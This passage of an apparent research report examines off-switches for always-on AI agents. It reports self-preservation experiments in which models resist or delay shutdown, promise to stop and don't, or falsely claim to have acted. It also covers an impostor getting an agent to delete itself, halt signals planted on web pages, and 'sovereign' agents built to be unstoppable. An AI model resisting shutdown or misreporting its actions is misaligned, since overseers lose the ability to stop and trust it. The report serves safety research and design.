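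There is no research on whether people who get around usage limits also get around safety stops. Scripts that wait for a limit to reset probably don't add much risk. The one SourcePulse describes looks for specific messages about usage limits, so it should ignore other refusals. A list of backup models is a greater concern because the agent can switch to them without any further decision from the owner. If someone sets up the list because of outages, it will also apply to any later safety stop that looks like an outage. Usage limits and unreliable service therefore weaken safety stops, because they give people who aren't trying to evade anything a good reason to configure a second provider.

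Providers could reduce the problem by agreeing on one error code for safety stops that programs like OpenClaw would treat as final. OpenClaw could also halt on unfamiliar errors when an agent can send or delete things. Some overnight jobs would then fail because of harmless glitches, and owners would have to accept those failures to have a stop that works.

### Models that run at home

A provider can't cut off a model that runs on the user's own computer. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough machine can run the model without an account. Axios reported in April that some users were exploring this to avoid usage limits. As with backup lists in general, there are no figures on how many did.

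This frees the owner from the weekly limit, the risk of a sudden price rise and dependence on a single firm. However, the agent may be slower or less capable, and the owner has to pay for the computer and electricity. The owner also gives up any monitoring the provider would have done, so no company will block the conversation if the agent misreads its instructions overnight.

An order like the one in June would do little here, because even if the developer took down the download page, copies that people already had would keep working. Moonshot AI has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. If the weights of Kimi K2.7 are also public, at least one of the models that reproduced the Fable 5 exploit can't be shut off by any provider.

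The owner, by contrast, may find such an agent easier to stop. The model, the program and the schedule are all on one machine, so unplugging it stops everything until the power returns, and no second provider takes over. But an owner who is away from home cannot unplug it, and neither can anyone else the agent is bothering. If the owner runs the downloaded model on a rented server instead, the hosting company can switch the server off, though it may not know that an agent is running there.

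## How often people interrupt their agents, and why they want them to continue

An off-switch only helps if the owner notices a problem and decides it matters enough to unplug the computer or type "stop". The best figures on how often people step in come from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow sessions in its own product from start to finish. There is much less evidence about people who leave agents running for days, and most of it comes from their own written accounts.

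### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides work into turns, which begin when Claude starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic also measured how often users interrupt a turn and how often they enable full automatic approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission for each step.

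Full automatic approval and interruptions both become more common as users gain experience. Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise: new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

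That is plausible, but averages can't confirm it. If some experienced users approved everything and walked away while others watched closely and interrupted often, both rates would still rise. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default then, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to suit themselves.

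People interrupt agents for many reasons other than stopping harm. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. This category comes closest to describing a runaway agent, but it also includes users who got tired of waiting. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

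### The longest runs, and a second set of figures

Anthropic also tracked the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was steady across model releases, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Anthropic concludes that Claude could handle more independence than users give it.

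*SWE-chat*, a later Stanford study (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), provides a partial check on these figures. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. The table compares the two sets of figures for Claude Code.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
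| Turns that users interrupt | About 5% for new users and 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent writes |
| Turns in which Claude stops to ask | More than users interrupt | 3.0% to 3.2% |

The two studies differ on whether people or agents stop the work more often. The Stanford developers are early adopters, and the research teams may count questions differently, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical. If agents ask questions as rarely as they appear to in the Stanford study, an unattended agent will seldom stop to check with anyone.

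Developers correct agents much more often than they interrupt them. In about 46% of prompts in the Stanford data, developers push back on what the agent has just done, for example by reporting that it doesn't work. They can do this because the agent stops and waits at the end of each turn. A Ralph loop sends the agent straight into another round, which removes the pause in which developers most often step in.

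Baumann and colleagues are also less confident than Anthropic that agents should have more independence. Developers saved only about 59% of the agents' code to their projects. When the agent wrote nearly all the saved code, the median cost was $2.71 per 100 lines, compared with $0.92 when the developer and the agent shared the writing. The tasks may have differed, so this doesn't prove that sharing the work saves money. Still, an agent's ability to keep going seems to be a poor measure of how much useful work it will do.

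### When approval becomes a habit

Later figures suggest that step-by-step approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A high rate is expected, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they think more carefully about plans. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

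Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the common complaint that people stop reading requests after approving dozens of them.

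Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Claude now goes ahead with actions that a classifier labels safe. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This should halt an unattended session until someone returns, which makes it a useful off-switch when nobody is watching. But if the classifier misses a harmful action, the user no longer gets a request that might have made them check it. Anthropic also recommends auto mode for leaving Claude to work for hours, when users are least likely to interrupt it.

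### What OpenClaw users want from delegation

OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines, so nobody has session records for it comparable to Anthropic's. For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts of using OpenClaw, then to label what mattered to each writer, which part of the agent this concerned and whether the writer got what they wanted. They sorted the resulting 73,093 posts into six groups.

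| What mattered to the writer | Share of posts in which the writer got it |
|---|---|
| The agent acting on its own toward the user's goals | 77.3% |
| Being able to see, approve and answer for what it does | 53.9% |
| Keeping the cost down | 47.9% |
| The agent working reliably and being repairable | 46.9% |
| Limiting what it can access | 44.4% |
| Being able to set it up and use it at all | 42.8% |

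Users were much happier with what the agent could do alone than with how reliably it did it. One user warned that free models would "quietly ship you a stub and move on", leaving unfinished work that looked complete. People who can't trust the agent's finished work have to check it, which uses up some of the time they hoped to save. Writers got what they wanted in only 29.4% of posts about the effort of supervising the agent.

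Complaints about approval requests show the conflict between reliability and control most clearly. One user asked how to stop a Mac mini from requesting permission for things the user had already told it to do. The user saw these interruptions as a sign of a faulty setup. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step. Users in either position have good reason to turn approvals off, even if they would like the agent to ask before doing something serious.

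A third user kept a single rule for an agent's outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human," and left the rest to the agent. Ma and colleagues found that setting limits beforehand and reading records afterwards took users little effort, while answering requests in the middle of a job was a burden. They recommend that an approval last as long as the user intended, and that requests arrive through the app the user already uses to talk to the agent. A durable stop would suit these users too, because they would not have to do anything while the agent is working properly.

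However, few of the posts are about stopping an agent. Based on the proportions that Ma and colleagues report, fewer than 3% were mainly about approvals and other points of intervention. People may rarely need to stop their agents, or they may not think about it until they do. The percentages also count posts rather than people, and one frustrated owner can write dozens. The language model that labelled the posts made some mistakes. People who post about a new agent in its first months are also unlikely to be typical of later users.

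### Why people leave agents running overnight

The benefit users describe most clearly is saved time. One of the Reddit users wrote, "Giving OpenClaw a pair of hands has freed up my hands!" Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a more extravagant account by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent did eight hours of work overnight, such as drafting project plans and booking travel. When the Mac mini running it went offline for six hours, Diamandis "felt withdrawal", as if a best friend had disappeared. An owner who feels that way about an outage has a strong reason to install a watchdog, and might hesitate to switch the agent off on suspicion alone.

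Others in Goldman's article are more cautious. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of getting all twenty steps right. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe would let an agent scan LinkedIn messages overnight but probably wouldn't let it answer customer feedback.

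Some users keep checking on the agents they leave running. Goldman also cites an investor's story about a friend who left a party early to get back to the agents. Early users described checking logs and reviewing results at all hours. This may help them catch mistakes quickly, but they get little of the rest that overnight agents are supposed to give them.

Drew Burdick, who runs a design company, gives a more detailed account in the newsletter Great Experiences. Burdick's rented server has 38 scheduled jobs that run 69 times a day in total. One job reads the calendar, inbox and accounts and sends a ranked briefing to Burdick's phone at seven each morning. Running everything costs an average of $21 a day, but the median is $11, because two days in the month went above $100. Burdick could easily miss those two days by checking only a typical day's spending.

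Burdick uses a separate program to check the agents' commands rather than relying on the agents to restrain themselves. In thirty days, the program blocked 863 commands, including 184 attempts to restart services. Burdick mostly presents this as protection against mistakes, but it also makes it harder for an agent to restart something its owner has switched off.

The off-switch failed for another reason. One process used so much memory that the operating system began killing programs, including one that the server's parts used to communicate with each other. The server then dropped off Burdick's private network and stopped responding to the phone. Burdick got in through the hosting company's emergency console, but an ordinary restart did nothing. Only cutting the power worked. A remote stop that runs on the same machine as the agent can fail when the agent is overloading that machine.

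Burdick later added memory and a watchdog that, unlike those that restart OpenClaw, kills the program using the most memory before the whole server becomes unreachable. Burdick now advises readers to write down a budget and an off-switch before letting anything run unattended.

### Two weeks with agents that ran day and night

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw agents more directly. They ran six around the clock on rented servers, gave them email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and had twenty AI researchers interact with them over two weeks. The researchers tried to make the agents fail, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often.

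Keeping the "always on" agents working took human effort. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run, partly because of bugs in OpenClaw. Someone would notice and either restart the job or message the agent to check its email. An upgrade during the study fixed some of these problems, but even afterwards the agents didn't use their heartbeats to pursue longer goals unless a person told them to.

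The agents readily started work that had no end, though. When a researcher asked one to keep watching a file, it launched two background scripts that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten files. The agent warned that so many processes would be hard to kill later, but it left the first two running and offered to build a larger version.

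In another test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They kept replying for at least nine days, and one set up a scheduled job to check for new messages. Together they used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure use. In the Stanford data, sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything used a median of 2.7 million tokens per 100 saved lines of code. If the two studies count tokens in the same way, the nine-day conversation used about as many tokens as two saved lines of code in those sessions. A spending limit would probably not catch a forgotten conversation this small, and the agents' owner might never notice it on a bill.

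Owners can also be too quick to stop an agent. Before these tests, one owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues call this an overreaction, but it was a reasonable mistake if the owner couldn't see who was keeping the conversation going. Stopping an agent unnecessarily usually does little harm if its work and memory are intact when it returns.

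One agent agreed to stop responding but couldn't, because the program running it started a new turn with every message. After a researcher accused it of violating their privacy, it said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute the channel and answered again whenever someone new addressed it. Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, kept working after Yue told it to stop.

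This study is also the source of the case Perez recounts, in which a stranger copied an owner's display name and got an agent to shut down, delete its files and hand over its privileges. In a channel where the agent already knew the impostor, it checked their account number and refused, but it accepted the name in a new private channel. Shapira and colleagues report in one place that the agent complied with the shutdown and in another only that it began preparing one.

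Requiring proof of identity for every stop would prevent this, but it could delay someone with a good reason to intervene. It would make more sense to let more people pause an agent, but allow only an owner whose identity the program has verified to delete it or change its ownership. The real owner can reverse a mistaken pause much more easily than the loss of the agent's memory.

### Owners who give up the off-switch

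A few projects aim to give the owner no way to stop the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes "sovereign" agents that run on decentralised networks of many independent computers. Each agent creates its own keys inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that outsiders can't read or change. Not even the person who launched the agent can take the keys or act in its place. People set up such agents mainly to earn money.

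*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that agents may soon also be able to pay for and extend their own operation without human help. Most of the owners described so far lose an off-switch as a side effect of wanting reliable service. These agents would be designed to run without one, so a better stop button would not help. Others would have to stop them, such as the suppliers of their computing power or the services where they spend their money.

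*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that even if an agent has a cryptocurrency wallet, whoever operates its model or servers can still shut them down. An agent that uses downloadable models on many computers would be much harder to stop, though it might still run out of money. It isn't clear how many people have knowingly launched an agent they can't stop, or whether any have regretted it.

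### What the figures leave out

The Claude Code studies count interruptions in sessions that a person started and could return to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 such sessions and finds that each prompt sets off around ten actions on average. It excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Much of that use is presumably scheduled and automated jobs, the ones people are most likely to leave unattended.

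Anthropic sees even less of agents like OpenClaw that reach its models through other companies' or users' programs. It can examine single actions but has no reliable way to link them into sessions. If a supervisor restarted one of these agents a minute after it stopped, Anthropic could not reliably tell that it was the same agent. In a sample of almost a million actions, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but that figure is probably too high because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none.

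Laboratory studies can't easily fill this gap because they are short. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used OpenClaw for five tasks in sessions of about 45 minutes. Researchers can study how much students trust the agent in that time, but not whether they remember a scheduled job three months later.

There are decent figures for how often programmers interrupt a coding agent, but none for how long a stop takes to work, how often the agent restarts afterwards, or how many agents their owners have forgotten. Some of this would be easy to measure. Anthropic could count the cloud tasks that have run for three months without anyone opening their results. OpenClaw could ask willing users to share the time between a stop command and the agent's last action, and whether the gateway was running again the next day without anyone restarting it.

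## Research on interruptibility, and what it assumes about the user

Researchers were studying interruptibility, meaning how well people can pause, redirect or stop an agent in time, long before users bought Mac minis to keep agents running. Two papers from 2016 supply much of the theory. Both are about how to build an agent that has no reason to avoid being stopped, and both assume that the person in charge wants the off-switch to work. That isn't always true of users who install watchdogs and backup models.

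### An agent that doesn't learn to avoid the button

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives nothing. The robot may learn that going outside earns less reward on average and stay indoors, although the outdoor work is more important. A more capable robot might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

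The first part of the solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. During an interruption, a second policy, such as "stop moving", overrides the usual one. I is 1 when someone has triggered an interruption and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that a triggered interruption takes effect. The agent therefore follows the interruption policy with probability θI and its usual policy with probability 1 − θI.

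Here θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect after someone presses the button. It has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what happens after it. It also has to rise toward 1 over time. So some stops fail by design while the agent is learning. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, θ equals 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, about 7% of stops still fail after a million steps. A smaller c lowers that share, but even a few failures would be hard to accept in an agent that can delete email.

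A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. This has to hold for any rule about when to interrupt and for any interruption policy, given a suitable schedule for θ. The comparison starts from the situations the agent reaches with interruptions included, and counts the reward each policy would collect from there if no more interruptions followed. The gap between the two rewards has to shrink to zero, so the agent in effect learns to act as if it won't be interrupted again.

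An agent that accounts for interruptions when it values its options fails this test. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can choose a path worth 2 or one worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time on the better path, that path's value falls to 1.75 or less, so the agent takes the other one, where nobody interrupts it. A safely interruptible agent still values the better path at 2.

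Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in how interruptions affect what they learn. Both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and both correct the table after every step. Q-learning adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa adds it to the discounted value of the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, but a person forces the robot to do something worth 0. Q-learning still uses the 1, so the interruption doesn't change the estimate. Sarsa uses the 0, which lowers the estimate for the step that led there, and the robot gradually learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating the table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

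The proofs for both methods assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments. They leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly use methods of this kind to train language models.

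The theory applies more to training than to daily use, because a language model's weights don't normally change while it works for a user. An OpenClaw owner who types "stop" therefore isn't teaching the model to avoid being stopped again.

The paper leaves for later the question of how an agent should handle scheduled interruptions, which is much closer to what users of persistent agents face. If the agent is "interrupted every night at 2am for one hour", it should accept the pause and also arrange its work so that the pause does little damage. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution. Programs that save an agent's progress to disk now prevent some of that damage without any new learning theory.

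### Letting a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would choose to leave its off-switch alone. A robot is considering an action but is uncertain of U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

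The robot's only aim is to do well by the person. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger in each case, U or 0. That can't be less than the value of acting at once or of switching off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the person stops the action only when it would be bad, and waiting has no other downside. The robot gains 4 by keeping its off-switch, even though it was right to be fairly confident in its plan.

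This advantage disappears if the robot is certain what the action is worth, because it then has nothing to learn from the person's choice. If it also expects the person to make mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. This is sometimes the right choice, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. In their model of an error-prone person, waiting for the person's decision is still worthwhile if the robot's uncertainty is large enough compared with the person's unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

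The robot also has no reason to preserve an off-switch that works at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person's decision with a lightning strike, which stops the robot just as effectively but carries no information about whether its action was good. A laptop's sleep timer is more like the lightning. A user who disables it makes the same calculation as the robot, and this is reasonable as far as their own interests go.

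### What happens after the stop

Neither the Off-Switch Game nor Orseau and Armstrong's framework deals with a lasting stop. The game ends once the person switches the robot off. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, an interruption is temporary by definition, and the agent returns to its own policy afterwards.

An agent could therefore meet both standards and still start running again immediately after being switched off, because the supervisor that restarts it has no policy to train and doesn't represent uncertainty about what its user wants. In the example above, suppose a supervisor restarts the robot every time and the action goes ahead anyway. Waiting for the person is then worth 5, the same as ignoring them, because their decision makes no difference even when the robot behaves perfectly.

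The theory also assumes that people will switch an AI off when they should. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that this requires them to judge when that is and then act on their judgement. Neither is certain, since they may be tempted to keep the benefits. As an alternative, Conitzer explores giving the AI the main goal of being shut down, and making shutdown easy only if it develops dangerous abilities. This also depends on people, because the safeguard is pointless, Conitzer writes, if they turn the AI back on at once and make it harder for it to shut itself down.

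People can also fail to use a switch that is in front of them. Perez describes a man trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, although any of them could have pressed the marked stop button beside them.

### When the user gains by removing the switch

The next example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Each run of an agent gains its user 10 with probability 0.9 and loses the user 40 with probability 0.1. The user catches a share q of the bad runs in time to prevent the loss. But the off-switch also causes unwanted interruptions, which make a share s of the good runs worth nothing.

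Without a switch, a run is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to the user on average. With one, it is worth 9(1 − s) − 4(1 − q), where s is the share of good runs the user spoils by using the switch and q is the share of bad runs the user catches. The user does at least as well with the switch if 4q is at least 9s. Someone who catches half the bad runs therefore benefits from the switch as long as it spoils less than about 22% of the good ones.

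Now suppose that a bad run also costs other people 60, perhaps because the agent sends them wrong invoices. The total cost of a bad run is then 100, and the user and the others together do better with the switch if 10q is at least 9s. If the user catches half the bad runs, s can be at most about 56%. The table shows some of the results.

| Off-switch, with half the bad runs caught | Value to the user | Loss to others | Total |
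|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| Spoils 10% of good runs | 6.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Spoils 30% of good runs | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Spoils 60% of good runs | 1.6 | 3.0 | −1.4 |

At 10%, the user and everyone else want to keep the switch, and at 60% it does more harm than good for both. At 30%, the user gains 0.7 per run by removing the switch, while other people lose 3. A user who counts only their own gains and losses would therefore remove it, without being careless or hostile. Above about 44%, the combined total is negative even with the switch, so everyone together would be better off if the agent didn't run at all.

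Sleep and power cuts are equally likely to interrupt good and bad runs, so q equals s. The user always gains by removing these interruptions, because the average run is worth 5 to them. For everyone together, the average run is worth −1, so even a random interruption helps, though not as much as leaving the agent off. If a bad run caused less than 50 in harm to other people, the average run would benefit the group as a whole, which would then have no reason to want the laptop to sleep either.

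A supervisor that restarts every interrupted run undoes the effect of the switch, returning the user's value to 5 and the total to −1. But if the agent saves its progress, so that a good run loses only 1 when it is interrupted, a user who catches half the bad runs should keep the switch however often it interrupts the good ones. Engineers who make resuming easy can therefore give users less reason to remove an off-switch, provided a person decides when the agent resumes.

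Real losses vary much more than those in this example. Users often catch a bad run after it has done some damage, as Summer Yue did. Nobody can give q and s real values yet, because the studies of how often people interrupt Claude Code don't record how many of those interruptions were justified.

### Experiments on agents that resist

Most experiments test whether the model accepts being stopped. In an early and much-discussed one from 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the experiment in detail.

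An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tried a similar task on three leading models and eliminated the resistance by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the results are poor evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reason for it are clear, because the models had a task to finish and had not been told that shutting down mattered more.

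Tests in more ordinary settings find lower rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine was due to be switched off. Each task had an official method and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually prohibited. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those. Blocking the official method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. Only some of the shortcuts involved avoiding a shutdown, so the rate of shutdown resistance was even lower.

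*ShutdownMod* tests whether seven models comply with a shutdown request inserted into the record of a task. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% and 3.6% of the time on two sets of coding problems, and 1.4% of the time on recorded sessions with real developers. Many of the reasons they gave were about the work, for instance that it was almost done. One shutdown request said that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop. The user's spending limit might have been a useful off-switch, but Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to hurry, replying, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

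In those tests the models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. Without that option, Fable 5's non-compliance on the harder set of problems rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of this caution is useful. When the researchers hid a false shutdown request in files the agent read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one. Giving the agent a way to verify the sender seems better than training it to be more obedient, which can make it easy to sabotage, or more suspicious, which can make it hard to control.

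*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. It put 15 models through 6,944 simulated conversations in which a person leaves the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down or handing its work to a replacement. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the conversations, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include mild cases, where the agent protests and then complies, but in 70% of all the cases counted, what the person needed never happened.

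The researchers built these scenarios to put pressure on the agent, and the simulated person goes silent after handing over the decision, so the rates don't predict how often a stop command will fail for an OpenClaw owner. The differences between scenarios are more informative. The agent blocked the outcome in 24% of conversations when it faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when it faced a restriction. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of conversations, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. An owner would probably want the agent to hesitate in that case. The agents objected at least as often when a cost cut threatened an ordinary tool rather than the agent itself, so a general drive to survive is a poor explanation for all of these results.

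When the agent had to carry out the shutdown itself and showed self-preservation, it blocked the shutdown 82% of the time, usually by agreeing and then putting it off. When the shutdown was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent interfered, it blocked it less than half the time, which is a good reason to give tasks an expiry. The agents' statements were also unreliable. In 35% of self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. A user who reads "I'm shutting down now" on a phone should still check whether the process has ended.

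*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and calls their evidence for it weakly positive, because researchers can't yet separate such a tendency from the effects of scenario design. The newer results fit that judgement, but they have a gap that matters for persistent agents. A model passes *ShutdownMod* by replying that it will terminate, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish that the process stays off.

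### Stopping an agent whose user won't

A user who sets an agent to harass someone does not want to stop it, and the victim cannot access the process or the credentials. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests whether outsiders could halt such an agent through the web pages it reads. Its benchmark, KillBench, uses 550 harmful requests, including requests to collect personal data and spread misinformation. The researchers placed a halt signal on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped.

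The best of the four kinds of signal immediately stopped the agent in an average of 47.1% of runs, excluding those in which the agent had already refused on its own. The highest rate for any single setup was 98.11%. But when the operator had told the agent to ignore such signals, the best method's success rate with one model, Grok 4.3, fell from about 71% to 31%. These figures are upper bounds because the researchers made sure the agent saw the signal, and on the open web it might never visit the right page.

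The signals also stop harmless agents, which is the greater difficulty. With no signal, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of a set of legitimate tasks. The least disruptive of the three effective signals reduced that to 22%, and the other two reduced it to less than 2%.

In terms of the earlier example, the least disruptive signal catches about half the bad runs and spoils roughly 72% of the good ones that would have succeeded. That exceeds even the 56% threshold for everyone combined, so a website with that mix of visitors would do better without the signal. The signal could be worth using on a page where most agents are there to do harm. Lee and colleagues suggest placing signals only where misuse does the most damage, such as payment pages or bulk downloads.

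Even a perfect signal would end only the current run. The user could start the agent again and send it to a different site, and a supervisor could do so without waiting for the user.

### Agents interrupted in the middle of a task

Users interrupt agents more often to add a detail or correct a mistake than to shut them down, and a separate group of benchmarks tests how well agents cope with such changes. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks on websites. Partway through, a message from the user added to the request, corrected it or withdrew part of it.

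Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, reached the updated goal in about 55% of the tasks where the user added something, and the other models did so in 23% to 44%. The models made most of their progress within ten actions of the message and little after that. On tasks that an agent failed both with and without the new information, it tended to generate more text after the interruption without making progress. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. If corrections worked reliably, users would less often have to choose between letting a mistake continue and throwing away the run.

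Voice agents have trouble returning to their work after an interruption. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests five that were instructed to do so. On average they resumed after 74% of pauses, but after only 49% of interruptions in which the user asked a question. *IHBench* (2026) examines the same problem in step-by-step business calls, such as in healthcare or telecoms. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) gives agents that navigate physical spaces a second task partway through the first and checks whether they go back to the first.

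An agent fails these resumption tests if it stays stopped, and fails a shutdown test if it carries on. Both standards make sense, but training an agent to do well on one could easily make it worse at the other, particularly when the user says something ambiguous like "hold on", which might mean a few seconds or until further notice. No benchmark in either group measures whether an agent that should stay off is still off the next morning.

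### Developers' rules on accepting shutdown

AI companies have begun to write down how their models should respond to being stopped. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, and defines safety as not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that its models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. The robot in the Off-Switch Game defers for a similar reason, because it is unsure of its own judgement, but Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight even when Claude feels sure.

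Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is more specific. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules directly address the behavior of the models in *ShutdownMod* that kept going because they were nearly finished. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

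OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, adds a time limit. The September 2025 version requires an agent that works independently to have an agreed scope, including a time or condition at which it must cease all activity unless someone renews its approval. The model is responsible for following this rule, but it can do so only if it has access to the date the approval began. If a scheduler starts a fresh session every hour, each session may treat the task as new and restart the time limit, so the program has to store that date.

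All these rules apply to the model, but a restart doesn't need the model's agreement. When launchd or a watchdog brings an agent back, the model may have no record that anyone stopped it, and it will then continue even if it was trained to accept shutdown. A developer could fix part of this by having the program record each deliberate stop and show the record to the model at the next start. A model trained to accept shutdown might then request confirmation before continuing. A "stay-off" file, like the one suggested earlier for watchdogs, would be simpler and more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model.

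The rules could do more during setup, because users often ask an agent to help set up the machine it runs on. Someone who tells a coding agent to "make sure this never goes down" will probably get a script that restarts the program whenever it stops, whether it crashed or the user turned it off. The agent could instead write a script that leaves the program off after a deliberate stop, and tell the user how to use it. The agent would still recover from crashes at night, and Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft would need only small changes to include this.

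## Kill switches held outside the agent

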